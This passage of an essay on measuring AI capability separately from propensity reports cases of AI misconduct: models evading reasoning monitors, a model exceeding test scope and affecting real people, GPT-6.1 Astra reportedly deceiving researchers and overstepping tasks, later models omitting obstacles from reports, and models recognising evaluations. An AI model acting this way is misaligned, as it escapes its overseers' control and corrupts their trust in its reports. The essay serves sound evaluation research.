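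OpenAI's tests also show why ability and tendency need separate measurements, since measuring only one would give the wrong impression of the model. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade the programs that monitor their reasoning. This finding is based largely on tests that instructed the models to do so, which measure ability. In other tests, Astra was less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions, which is evidence about its tendencies.

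The two kinds of test also depend on each other. A capability test is accurate only if the model tries, and a test of tendencies is accurate only if the model can't recognise the test and hide how it would otherwise behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reflects this dependence. In its argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), it first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and only then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If models get better at recognising tests, both kinds of evidence become weaker.

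### A compliant model can be unsafe

Compliance makes a model more useful and easier to control, but also easier to misuse. The consequences depend on the model's capability as well.

| Capability | Compliance | Ordinary requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Does the task as asked | Does them well, unless it gives priority to a rule that forbids them |
| High | Low | Does the task but may ignore limits on how | May or may not refuse, and safety rules don't reliably hold |
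| Low | High | Attempts the task and often fails | Attempts them with little effect |
| Low | Low | Is unreliable in every way | Does little harm and can look safe on a test |

A compliance score that treats all instructions alike would count every refusal of a harmful request as a failure. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest compliance of any model in Camassa and Shiller's conversations full of contrary examples, but on AgentHarm it was half as safe as Llama 3.1 70B by the official score. This is only one pair of models, and Llama 3.1 was also fairly compliant, but it shows that a high compliance score doesn't imply a high safety score. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that adding even neutral instructions to a harmful request can make models less likely to refuse it.

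A model with high capability and low compliance poses a different risk, because it may cause serious harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a case. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

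Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The figure applies to this setup and is weak evidence about ordinary use. Going beyond the intended scope also differs somewhat from breaking a stated instruction, so only some of this behavior may be non-compliance in the sense used here. Capability clearly contributed to the outcome, since a model with the same tendency but little hacking skill would probably have affected no one outside the simulation.

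### When instructions conflict

A model that refuses a harmful request may be following another instruction. Developers usually put their rules in a system message, which comes before the user's message and is supposed to take priority over it. For safety, which instructions a model follows when they conflict matters more than how many it follows.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested this with conflicting instructions that a program can check. They combined 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of opposite constraints. In one pair, the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. They gave each constraint in a pair priority once per task, which made 1,200 prompts.

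| Model | Follows a single constraint | Follows the system message in a conflict | Same, when the system message says "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 70B | 90% | 14% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 64% |

The models could meet most of these constraints when there was no conflict, so a lack of skill explains little of the drop. If a model ignored priority and picked one of the two constraints at random, it would follow the system message in roughly 40% to 45% of cases. Four of the six models were far below that, so they must have mostly followed the user or met neither constraint.

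Larger models did not always follow the system message more often. Across all versions of the test, including those with longer prompts, the large Llama model followed it 16% of the time and the small one 10%. GPT-4o followed it less often than GPT-4o mini (41% against 46%), although it was slightly better at following single constraints. Following instructions and prioritizing the right one therefore seem to be partly separate skills or tendencies, though six models are too few to be sure.

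Geng and colleagues also found that models responded more to social cues, such as attributing a constraint to an expert or a majority, than to the difference between system and user messages. They suggest that models learned this deference from human text in pre-training. An attacker could exploit it by claiming to be someone important.

The results are weaker evidence about safety rules. A reader could reasonably take "at least 10 sentences" as a default that the user may change, and telling the model that it must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's compliance rate from 47% to 64%. A ban on revealing private data is harder to interpret that way. All six models are also old, and some developers have since trained models specifically on conflicts between instructions. A test of current models would need to include conflicts where obeying the user would cause real harm.

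### Low risk because of low ability

Two decisions from the autumn of 2026 show how evaluators and developers combine evidence about ability and tendency. One concerned Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put much less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

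A judgement that rests on limited capability has to be repeated as capability grows. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, Anthropic had already raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

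OpenAI made the other decision in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Yet in internal tests it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, named two tests on which it did worse than its predecessor. They measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

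If these press reports are right, capability rose from one model to the next while some kinds of compliance fell, as in some of the training experiments. But the reports don't give scores, and a more capable model can commit more violations without being more prone to them. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in one action out of 1,000. Over a task of 100 actions, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once. If a more capable version with the same rate works on its own for 1,000 actions, the chance is about 63%. To tell whether the tendency got worse, OpenAI would need the rate of violations per action as well as per task.

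OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often left out obstacles they had met, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. The models could therefore report obstacles when the instructions emphasised it, which suggests a tendency more than an inability. An average over all the alignment tests would have hidden both the improvement and the omissions.

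### What separate scores would add

Regulators have begun to refer to AI systems' propensities as well as their abilities, though this doesn't establish how to measure propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* cites the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI among the sources that suggest considering propensities when explaining and predicting how AI systems behave. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its safety practices fit the Code.

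Separate scores would be most useful for predicting what happens when a model improves. Models A and B from the earlier example had the same harm score of 20%, but A attempted 80% of harmful tasks and B attempted 25%. If their successors attempted the same share of tasks but completed 90% of the work, A's harm score would rise to 72% and B's to 22.5%. An evaluator with only the original harm scores could not have predicted this difference.

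The same applies to a judgement like METR's that risk is low. If the reason is that the model would fail if it tried, the evaluator should test again whenever the model gains relevant skills or tools. If the reason is that the model rarely tries, further training matters more, even if it doesn't change capability. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, so evaluators shouldn't assume that either reason holds for a much larger model without new tests.

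Estimates of tendency need many trials, because the behaviours that matter most may be rare. If a model breaks no rules in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate of violations is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would break a rule in 10,000 of them. Capability tests need fewer trials, since a single success shows that a model can do something.

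The calculation also assumes that models behave the same way in tests and in use. In September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. If such a model follows rules more carefully in tests, running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. Evaluators would also need evidence from ordinary use, where violations are harder to find and nobody knows in advance which requests will lead to them.
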